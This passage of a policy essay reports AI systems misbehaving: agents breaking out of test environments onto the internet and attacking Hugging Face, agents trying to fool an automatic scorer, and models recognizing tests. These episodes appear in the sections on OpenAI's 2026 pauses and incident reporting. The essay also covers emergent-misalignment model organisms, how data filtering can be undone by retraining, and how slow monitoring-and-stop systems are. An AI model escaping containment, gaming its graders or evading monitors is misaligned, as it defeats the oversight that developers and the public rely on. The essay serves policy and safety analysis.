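where L is the error and C is the amount of computing that training takes. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computing the developer used, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the error shrinks as C grows. To fit the law, the developer trains several small models by the same method, measures their errors, and finds the values of a, b and c that match best. It then extends the law by putting in the large model's C.

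Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 1 and that small models have errors of 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63 after 1, 10 and 100 units of computing. Subtracting c leaves 1.00, 0.79 and 0.63, so this part of the error falls by about 21% with every tenfold increase in computing. Four more tenfold increases, to a million units, would reduce it to about 0.25. The forecast for the large model is therefore an error of 1.25.

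OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company very accurately predicted the model's final error on a collection of computer code, using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such relationships have held while models grew by a factor of a million, but that they are only observed patterns and may break down beyond the range tested so far.

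Developers mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, and they can't learn that from its error in predicting words. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

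But the method uses the logarithm of the success rate, so it works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. The small models may never succeed at tasks that require a dangerous ability, and then there is no trend to extend.

A trend can also reverse. OpenAI's earlier models got worse as they grew on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results and found that test scores followed a simple scaling law closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites slightly more hopeful evidence that a model's error in predicting words corresponds to its ability as long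 as the training text stays the same. A developer that changes the text to get a better model can't count on the error to predict ability.

### How large are the errors for dangerous abilities?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how leading models would score on tests for agents, and anyone can now check the forecast. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time. These ratings reflect which of two models' answers people prefer. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict agent test scores from the ratings. When they tried the method on 38 older models, its typical error for the leading ones was about 9.5 percentage points.

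For January 2026 they expected a score of 55% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, or 66% if developers gave their agents better tools and instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% a few months later. Both Claude scores come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used 35 of the 40 exercises and its own set-up, but the higher forecast was still 23 points below Opus 4.5's score, more than twice the typical error.

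The same method did better on programming. It predicted a score between 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well agents repair real software, and Anthropic reported about 81% for Opus 4.5.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it left out models that use extra computing to reason before answering. Castle Bravo's designers didn't know that their forecast also left something out.

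*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the abilities of models that appear about six months later. For all but one method, the error grew the more the new model surpassed the strongest model used for calibration. The exception, in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, underestimated how well the first reasoning models of early 2025 would do in mathematics.

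Rare behavior is even harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports an experiment that used a sample of 44 prompts to predict the worst result a model would give on a larger set. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models at some set sizes. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, the worst actual probability was 246 times the forecast. These errors are in the dangerous direction, unlike those in Fermi's early readings. The experiment covered only one kind of score and one collection of prompts, so the size of the errors doesn't apply to misbehavior in general.

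Forecasting works better for the next size of model than for much larger ones. A safety probe is a small detector that a developer trains on a model's internal activity, for example to flag harmful requests. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits scaling laws to at least three smaller models in a family and predicts how often a probe will be wrong on the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the true error rate in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the last two models came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. These predictions help a developer choose safeguards before building the next model, but they don't forecast what that model will be able to do.

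### Giving a model a fault on purpose

Researchers can create a fault in a model too weak to do much harm with it, instead of waiting for one to appear. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. One fault they often study this way is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

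In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a model with 14 billion weights to test whether such a fault is easy to cure. They took 6,000 pairs of answers to questions about money, with one risky and one safe answer in each pair, and trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. At intervals they asked it the same eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another AI model score the answers.

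The risky advice quickly made the model misaligned. Just 40 safe examples then seemed to correct this, and the model stayed well-behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

The stand-in was useful here because the researchers learned that the safeguard was doubtful by training a small model to give bad financial advice. A developer that had relied on the first result would have put a useless safeguard into a much more capable model. The mistake had nothing to do with the model's size, so the researchers could have made it with a larger model too, at much greater expense.

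Eight questions also make a coarse test. The researchers in the original study had picked these eight for their interesting results, and the misalignment rate on them was 20%, against 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The effect does show up in broader tests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts to test three models, trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports respectively. The models gave misaligned answers outside their own topic 27%, 35% and 27% of the time.

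### Do such findings hold for larger models?

The best evidence on scale comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated both training runs with a different random starting point.

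Their test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, which each model completed three times. One is about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its twin trained on insecure code wrote that it would come after the person with a gun. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The table gives the gap between the twins' scores, so a higher number means that the insecure code did more damage.

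| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap in first run | Gap in second run | Clear effect in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | one run |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | one run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | one run |
| Seven others | 4–120 | – | – | neither |

A researcher who had tried only the smallest models would have concluded that insecure code does no broader damage. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and damage was 0.67, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since a model with 120 billion weights showed no clear effect and one with 30 billion did in one run.

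An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights had found a weak, statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction. Anyone who extended that trend to larger models would have expected them to be safer.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during training and found a possible remedy, which is to stop training early. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and at the last checkpoint without clear misalignment they had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping there would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. The researchers could learn this from the largest models but not from the smallest, which never became misaligned. Anyone could already download the largest models, so making a copy misaligned added little danger as long as nobody gave it tools.

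### Leaving the dangerous part out

Developers can also train a model without the knowledge that would make it dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a second AI model to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed from one stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing.

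The filtered models did much worse on questions about the forbidden subjects and about as well as before on everything else. To simulate a theft, the researchers then trained the models on the missing material. The models resisted relearning it for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect a real thief to find it harder to get good training material than computing time.

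This method comes closest to the harmless prototype Brooks had in mind, because the dangerous function is missing. A thief has to supply a filtered model with the missing knowledge, whereas with an ordinary model the thief only has to train away its refusals.

They may not have to supply much, though. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a summary of the relevant research, and an agent with a web browser can look that up. A further treatment that disrupts the models' internal processing of such topics made them worse at using the summaries. No model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the summary.

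O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer could hold the sensitive documents in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. For a trial model, this would restore a safeguard similar to the payroll prototype's lack of a connection to the bank. The developer could connect the database for a supervised test and disconnect it afterwards, which is impossible with knowledge already in the weights.

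Results on larger scales are mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and phrases instead of whole documents from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a stronger effect on larger models, so filtering may work better on the largest models, where it matters most.

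*DETER* (2026) is less encouraging about theft. In its largest experiment, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after only 100,000 tokens of retraining. Extra training that pushed the model away from the subject raised that to 2.09 million, still a tiny amount. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* is much higher, at 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. A model may quickly recover the style and vocabulary of medical writing without learning the facts needed to pass an exam. Until somebody settles this, a developer shouldn't assume that a filtered model is safe if stolen.

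### Could this work for programming?

Programming is a much harder case than biology because the useful and dangerous skills overlap so heavily. A programmer looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as an attacker looking for a way to break in. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts that come from a small part of the training text. It doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as rudeness, and the ability to program also comes from a great deal of text.

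A developer could still leave material about attacks out of the training data, but the model might work out much of it anyway. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an April 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute suggested that skill at attacking may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, a developer can't remove the skill without giving up much of what customers pay for.

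Claude Opus 5 provides a partial test, because Anthropic says it avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks. In the company's own evaluation, according to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at turning them into working attacks. Models seem to learn to find flaws through ordinary programming training, while exploiting them may depend more on specialized training. But Opus 5 is also a cheaper model than Mythos 5, so it might have been worse at exploiting flaws even with that training. And a thief with a good list of flaws could use another model or a human expert to turn them into attacks.

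### Safe because something is missing

A stand-in is safe because it lacks whatever makes the full model dangerous, but the failure its developer is looking for may depend on what was left out. Bacteria that die outside the laboratory can't show how a hardier strain would spread. OpenAI's earlier models gave little warning of what a more persistent one would do when it reached the limits of its test computer. A model that has never learned about pathogens can't show whether its refusals would stop someone determined to extract that knowledge.

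Researchers run into this problem even when they study safeguards. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Using smaller models made their experiment safe and affordable, but because those models would have lacked dangerous abilities anyway, the experiment can't confirm that filtering removes them.

A safer stand-in can be informative because many failures appear in a weaker form first. Three of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's table showed emergent misalignment in one run out of two, as one would expect if the fault develops gradually. In a medical-advice experiment they cite, a model with 8 billion weights gave misaligned answers between 0% and 9% of the time, and a related model with 32 billion did so about 42% of the time. GPT-4's success on most HumanEval problems also continued a trend that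 began in far smaller models.

If a failure still occurs in the stand-in but more rarely, the developer can compensate by running more tests. Suppose it happens once in 100 sessions with the full model and once in 10,000 with the stand-in. In 300 sessions, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once with the full model but only a 3% chance with the stand-in. Running 30,000 sessions of the stand-in raises that chance to 95%. If each of those sessions costs a hundredth as much, the total cost is the same and the danger is much lower. More sessions don't help if the stand-in can't fail in that way at all.

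Researchers can also make a failure or an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method in which they train small models on the task in question, so that the ability appears in weaker models. They measure how the amount of extra training changes the point at which the ability appears, then estimate where that point would be with no extra training. Using small models alone, the method predicted whether an ability would have appeared in models with up to four times as much computing. The review adds that abilities generally emerge at similar stages when developers repeat a training run, although some runs differ substantially.

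This helps only if somebody recognizes the weak form for what it is, and a rate between 0% and 9% is easy to dismiss as noise. One way to learn which early signs are reliable is to practice forecasting on existing models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecaster on the behavior of 12 weaker models and tests it on 5 stronger ones, using training data that is also new to the forecaster. A developer could do the same with its own past models before trusting a forecast about its next one.

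The developer would still have to choose how close the stand-in should be to the full model. If a forecast can reach only four times the stand-in's computing, the stand-in needs at least a quarter of the full model's computing. In the invented scaling law above, a quarter of the computing raises the error only from 1.25 to about 1.29, so the two models would probably share most of their abilities, including the dangerous ones, and the developer would have to guard the stand-in nearly as well as the full model. A stand-in with a thousandth of the computing would be much safer to run, but a forecast from it would have to reach 250 times further.

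## What must be in place before a full trial model is trained or used?

Stand-ins have limits, and a developer eventually has to decide whether to train the full model. Rules can apply at four points: before training, during training, before staff start using the model for their work, and before release. Only the first comes before there are any weights to steal or misuse. But companies and lawmakers wrote most of their early rules for release, and have been adding earlier checks since.

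Preparing early also makes risk management less of a burden. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing this work before the final training run for that reason. Suppose a model takes four months to train and its safeguards take three months to build. A company that builds the safeguards while planning the model loses no time. If it waits until training ends, it has to leave an expensive model idle for three months, and its researchers will be tempted to use it anyway.

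### What the companies promise

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and at the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

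| Point | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No separate demand | Extreme caution if OpenAI forecasts that the model will reach this level |
| During training | Security controls that protect the model | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Before internal use | For cyber abilities, safeguards against misbehavior by the model before large-scale use | The same safeguards as during training, whatever the release plans |
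| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

The halt is weaker than it looks, because it lasts only until OpenAI itself specifies what a Critical model requires. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

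The framework automatically covers every leading model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as internal-only agents that substantially advance what AI can do. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might not have been covered automatically, since OpenAI didn't plan to release it and it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI can apply the framework to a model early if it forecasts a severe risk.

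The framework's threshold for Critical self-improvement is of little use before training, because both of its signs require a model to test. One sign is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would have been working with the model for months by the time it could establish that. The other sign, an agent that outperforms human research scientists, should show up sooner.

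Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models instead.

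Anthropic has a point about competitors, but under this policy it is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on the day the policy took effect, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. It had not done such a review before using earlier models internally.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches one. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) explains that bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan. In the September 2025 version of its framework, DeepMind requires a safety review before it launches a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could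 greatly accelerate AI research. But a small team testing a model's hacking skills, as OpenAI's did in July, would probably not count as large-scale use.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these companies' policies. Each company generally judges for itself whether the conditions are met. In arguing for a federal law, OpenAI acknowledges that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for these risks.

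### How OpenAI's rules worked in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best test of whether such rules work, because one of its models reached the company's highest threshold and the company had to stop work more than once.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Announces that it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
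| August 28 | Lifts the hold on the largest run |
| September 1–3 | Designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, then begins to release it |
| September 20 | Stops training and evaluating its most capable models after one in training reaches the internet |
| October 1 | Resumes training without live internet access |
| November 9 | Introduces a central system for stopping research jobs |
| November 18 | Publishes a policy with a safety review between stages of development |

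OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, using them as stand-ins to decide whether the full trial was safe enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the end of the hold to August 28, four days before the company concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

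The framework did have an effect, since OpenAI slowed Astra on suspicion alone. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if abilities advanced faster than safety work. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. A spokesperson denied the report and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to the head of safety.

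But OpenAI did not keep to the order it planned. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it could no longer rule that level out for Astra. The company was deciding on the requirements for such a model when the model was already on its servers. Brooks expected people to work out requirements in roughly this way, by looking at a running version, but these requirements were meant to make that version safe.

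One of the new measures, encrypting checkpoints, addresses METR's worry about stored weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists it among the steps the company took to secure the internal development of Astra and similar models. A thief who copies an encrypted file without the key gets nothing useful. OpenAI still has to decrypt a model to run it, so encryption helps most with old checkpoints that nobody is using.

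The slowdown brought significant costs and research delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and many jobs were still paused in mid-August because their computing environments didn't meet the new standard. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to secure systems first. The company estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a fixed number of chips could do about one-sixth less of that work. Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety at OpenAI, said that staff could not proceed until the training runs met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

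The smaller runs could not have prevented the September incident, because they tested how models behaved, and a configuration error let the model onto the internet. Reports had disagreed about the date, but IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November policy, gives September 20 and an 11-day pause, which fits the restart on October 1.

The agents that tested OpenAI's defenses during the pause found vulnerabilities in almost every service it had left connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's makers have since released a fix. Anyone else who found the flaw first could have used it to attack a great many companies, so the search protected outsiders as well as OpenAI.

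Since the restart, OpenAI has trained its leading models in isolated environments with no live internet access, giving them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will reconsider when its safeguards improve enough, but that the company has not said what that would take. Because OpenAI hasn't set a condition in advance, it will have to make the decision at a time when reconnecting is commercially attractive.

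Outsiders have checked only part of this. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported on the restart.

### A safety case for every run

In aviation and nuclear power, a company that wants to operate something dangerous may have to make a written safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The burden of proof is on the developer, who can't just report that nothing has gone wrong so far. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to developing AI models, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deploying them.

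In a safety case for a training run, the developer might claim that the model can't do severe harm during the run. The developer could support this by showing that the model isn't capable enough. If it might be, the developer has to show that the model can't reach anything that matters, or that somebody will notice and stop it in time. The evidence could include tests on earlier checkpoints, attacks on the isolated environment and shutdown drills. A reviewer should then look for an assumption whose failure would defeat the whole argument. For Anthropic's three break-ins, that assumption would have been that the test computers were offline.

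On September 29, in guidelines for reinforcement learning, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings surprises. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists more immediate advice, such as penalizing models that exploit flaws in their training tasks and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines also recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further work. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use.

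Six weeks later, the aspiration had become a requirement for research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system OpenAI introduced on November 9. Every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor triggers a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all jobs stop, much as a reactor safety rod held back by an electromagnet drops in when the power fails.

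This should fix the automatic shutdown failure, one of the faults exposed by the September incident. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising and gave staff up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. In the worst case, more than an hour could pass before a model stopped. The long-running model that posted its result on GitHub needed only about an hour to get past its limits. An alert that automatically pauses the job would help much more than a faster stop.

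Requiring an approved safety case for each job also doesn't guarantee that each case is careful. A company that runs thousands of jobs will reuse the same arguments, much as OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards under its framework, and a reviewer who has approved 500 similar cases is unlikely to read the next one closely. Reuse makes sense when the jobs are alike. In July, though, the danger came from many agents interacting, which a case written for a single agent would not have covered.

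In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the policy of November 18 divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI relies on different protections at each one. During research, OpenAI can't yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. During internal deployment, staff use the model for practical work and can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its messaging system, and OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

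This order is closer to Asilomar than to Brooks's playpen because the strictest isolation comes first, when the company knows least about the model. The move from research to internal use is the risky step. Reviewers must decide whether to trust the model with real access from how it behaved without any, and it may have detected the test. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. This monitoring could catch a fault that the review missed, but by then the model can already affect outsiders.

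### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. All three deal with internal use in some way, but Transformer found them undemanding. The California and New York laws use almost identical words to require large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither law requires them to ask anyone's permission before training.

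California also requires the largest developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Transformer reports that a single science adviser there is responsible for reviewing the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but lawmakers dropped that provision after fierce opposition from companies. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said that outsiders cannot know what the summaries contain.

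Illinois will go slightly further from January 2028, when outside auditors will have to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, though they won't have to judge whether the plan is any good.

A company's promises have some legal force in California, where the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its published framework. That is a small sum for a leading company. At the illustrative price used earlier, two dollars per chip per hour, the 100,000 chips behind Astra would cost $1 million every five hours. The company might worry more about a public lawsuit than about the penalty.

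It therefore matters which promises a company puts in the framework it publishes for the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), as its official framework under the California law, and it also serves for the European Union's code. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models OpenAI uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. The promise to halt development at a Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond the law in places. The strongest promise about unreleased models may therefore be the hardest to enforce, although a court could disagree.

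The text of the EU's AI Act leaves a bigger gap. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI meant its July test to stay in an isolated environment, so it is at least unclear whether what the agents then did outside it counts as real-world testing.

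The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models do mention risks from development, and the accompanying code of practice builds on this. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with those duties. It asks developers to protect the weights and to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at suitable points during development. Under the code, developers should continue developing or using a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable.

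For a model that will go on sale in Europe, the code therefore makes up for much of the exclusion. What happens to a model that a company never intends to sell is less clear. OpenAI's research model was not intended for sale, and Stix and colleagues expect the same to be true of some of the most advanced future systems. A company could avoid European duties most easily by keeping its best model to itself, which would also leave the public knowing the least about it.

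### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, as saying that the attack seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving one of its leading models, released or not.

The first is unauthorized access to, or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, so Arnold is right about these three.

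The fourth, which is less clear-cut, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Incidents in a test designed to provoke such behavior don't count. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so that exception might not protect OpenAI. The agents did try to fool the automatic scorer, but a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI would also have had to accept that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that it did, because the law's definition of such a risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight.

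Arnold's "seemingly" is therefore about right for California. New York's final text largely follows California's definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits that wording much better.

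The European code also looks broader, since it gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, was already on the market, so the question of unreleased models might not have arisen.

OpenAI disclosed the attack the day after it made the connection, so a duty to report would have changed little for the public. It would matter more in a case like the German wiki, where OpenAI apparently knew what its agents had done and told nobody. A definition of reportable incidents that requires deaths or enormous damage would exclude near misses, so developers and regulators couldn't learn from these early warnings.

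### Should companies have to report on internal models?

METR objected in 2025 that developers who keep their models secret until release impose risks on the public without its knowledge or consent. Several people have since suggested remedies. Delaney and colleagues (2026) drew up a single standard for reports on internal use, which a company could use for California, New York and the EU code. The company would explain what could go wrong, and what it has done about it, both for models that misbehave by themselves and for disloyal employees. In April 2026 Senator Banks sought some of the same information less formally, by sending questions to AI companies.

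For the largest companies, preparing such reports would cost little compared with what they already spend on safety. OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing just to monitor part of its work, and a few more people writing reports would cost far less. Cost is still a reasonable objection, especially for small companies, so California imposes its fuller duties only on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

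Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed public report could help a thief or a disloyal employee. Companies can avoid most of this risk by reporting only to a regulator, but then everyone else has to trust the regulator to read and understand the reports. California has one adviser for the task. A company could instead publish its conclusions and have an outside auditor confirm them against the full report. METR did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, when it judged how much OpenAI's cuts to its report mattered.

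Reporting need not slow research much, because a company can keep working while it prepares a report. Having to wait for government approval before each training run would cause far more delay, especially if the regulator lacked the staff to judge the application. Judging by Anthropic's argument about competitors, companies would accept delay more easily if it applied to everyone. A law could impose the same delay on every company in one country, but not on foreign rivals.

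Regular reports can come too late. An OpenAI team first noticed agents on the internet around May 26, and the break-in at Hugging Face began 46 days later. If reports were due every three months, there would be only about an even chance of a deadline falling within those 46 days. Even then, the report would have contained only what its writers knew, and in early July the leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Prompt reports of unexplained breaches would have been more useful than quarterly summaries.

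Woodside objects that the state laws require more information about safety practices but set no minimum for their quality. A company could comply by reporting truthfully that it barely monitors its agents. The 2025 version of New York's bill set a minimum by barring developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left it out. Companies had reason to dislike such a vague standard, and nobody can yet say exactly what makes a powerful model safe to train.

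Lawmakers could start with things that are easier to count. A developer could report what share of its agents it monitors, how long it takes to stop one, and how many times its models broke their limits, along with the number of sessions. OpenAI already publishes a figure for how fast it can stop a job. If regulators had the same numbers from every company each quarter, they could ask a company with worsening numbers to explain them before it trained its next model.
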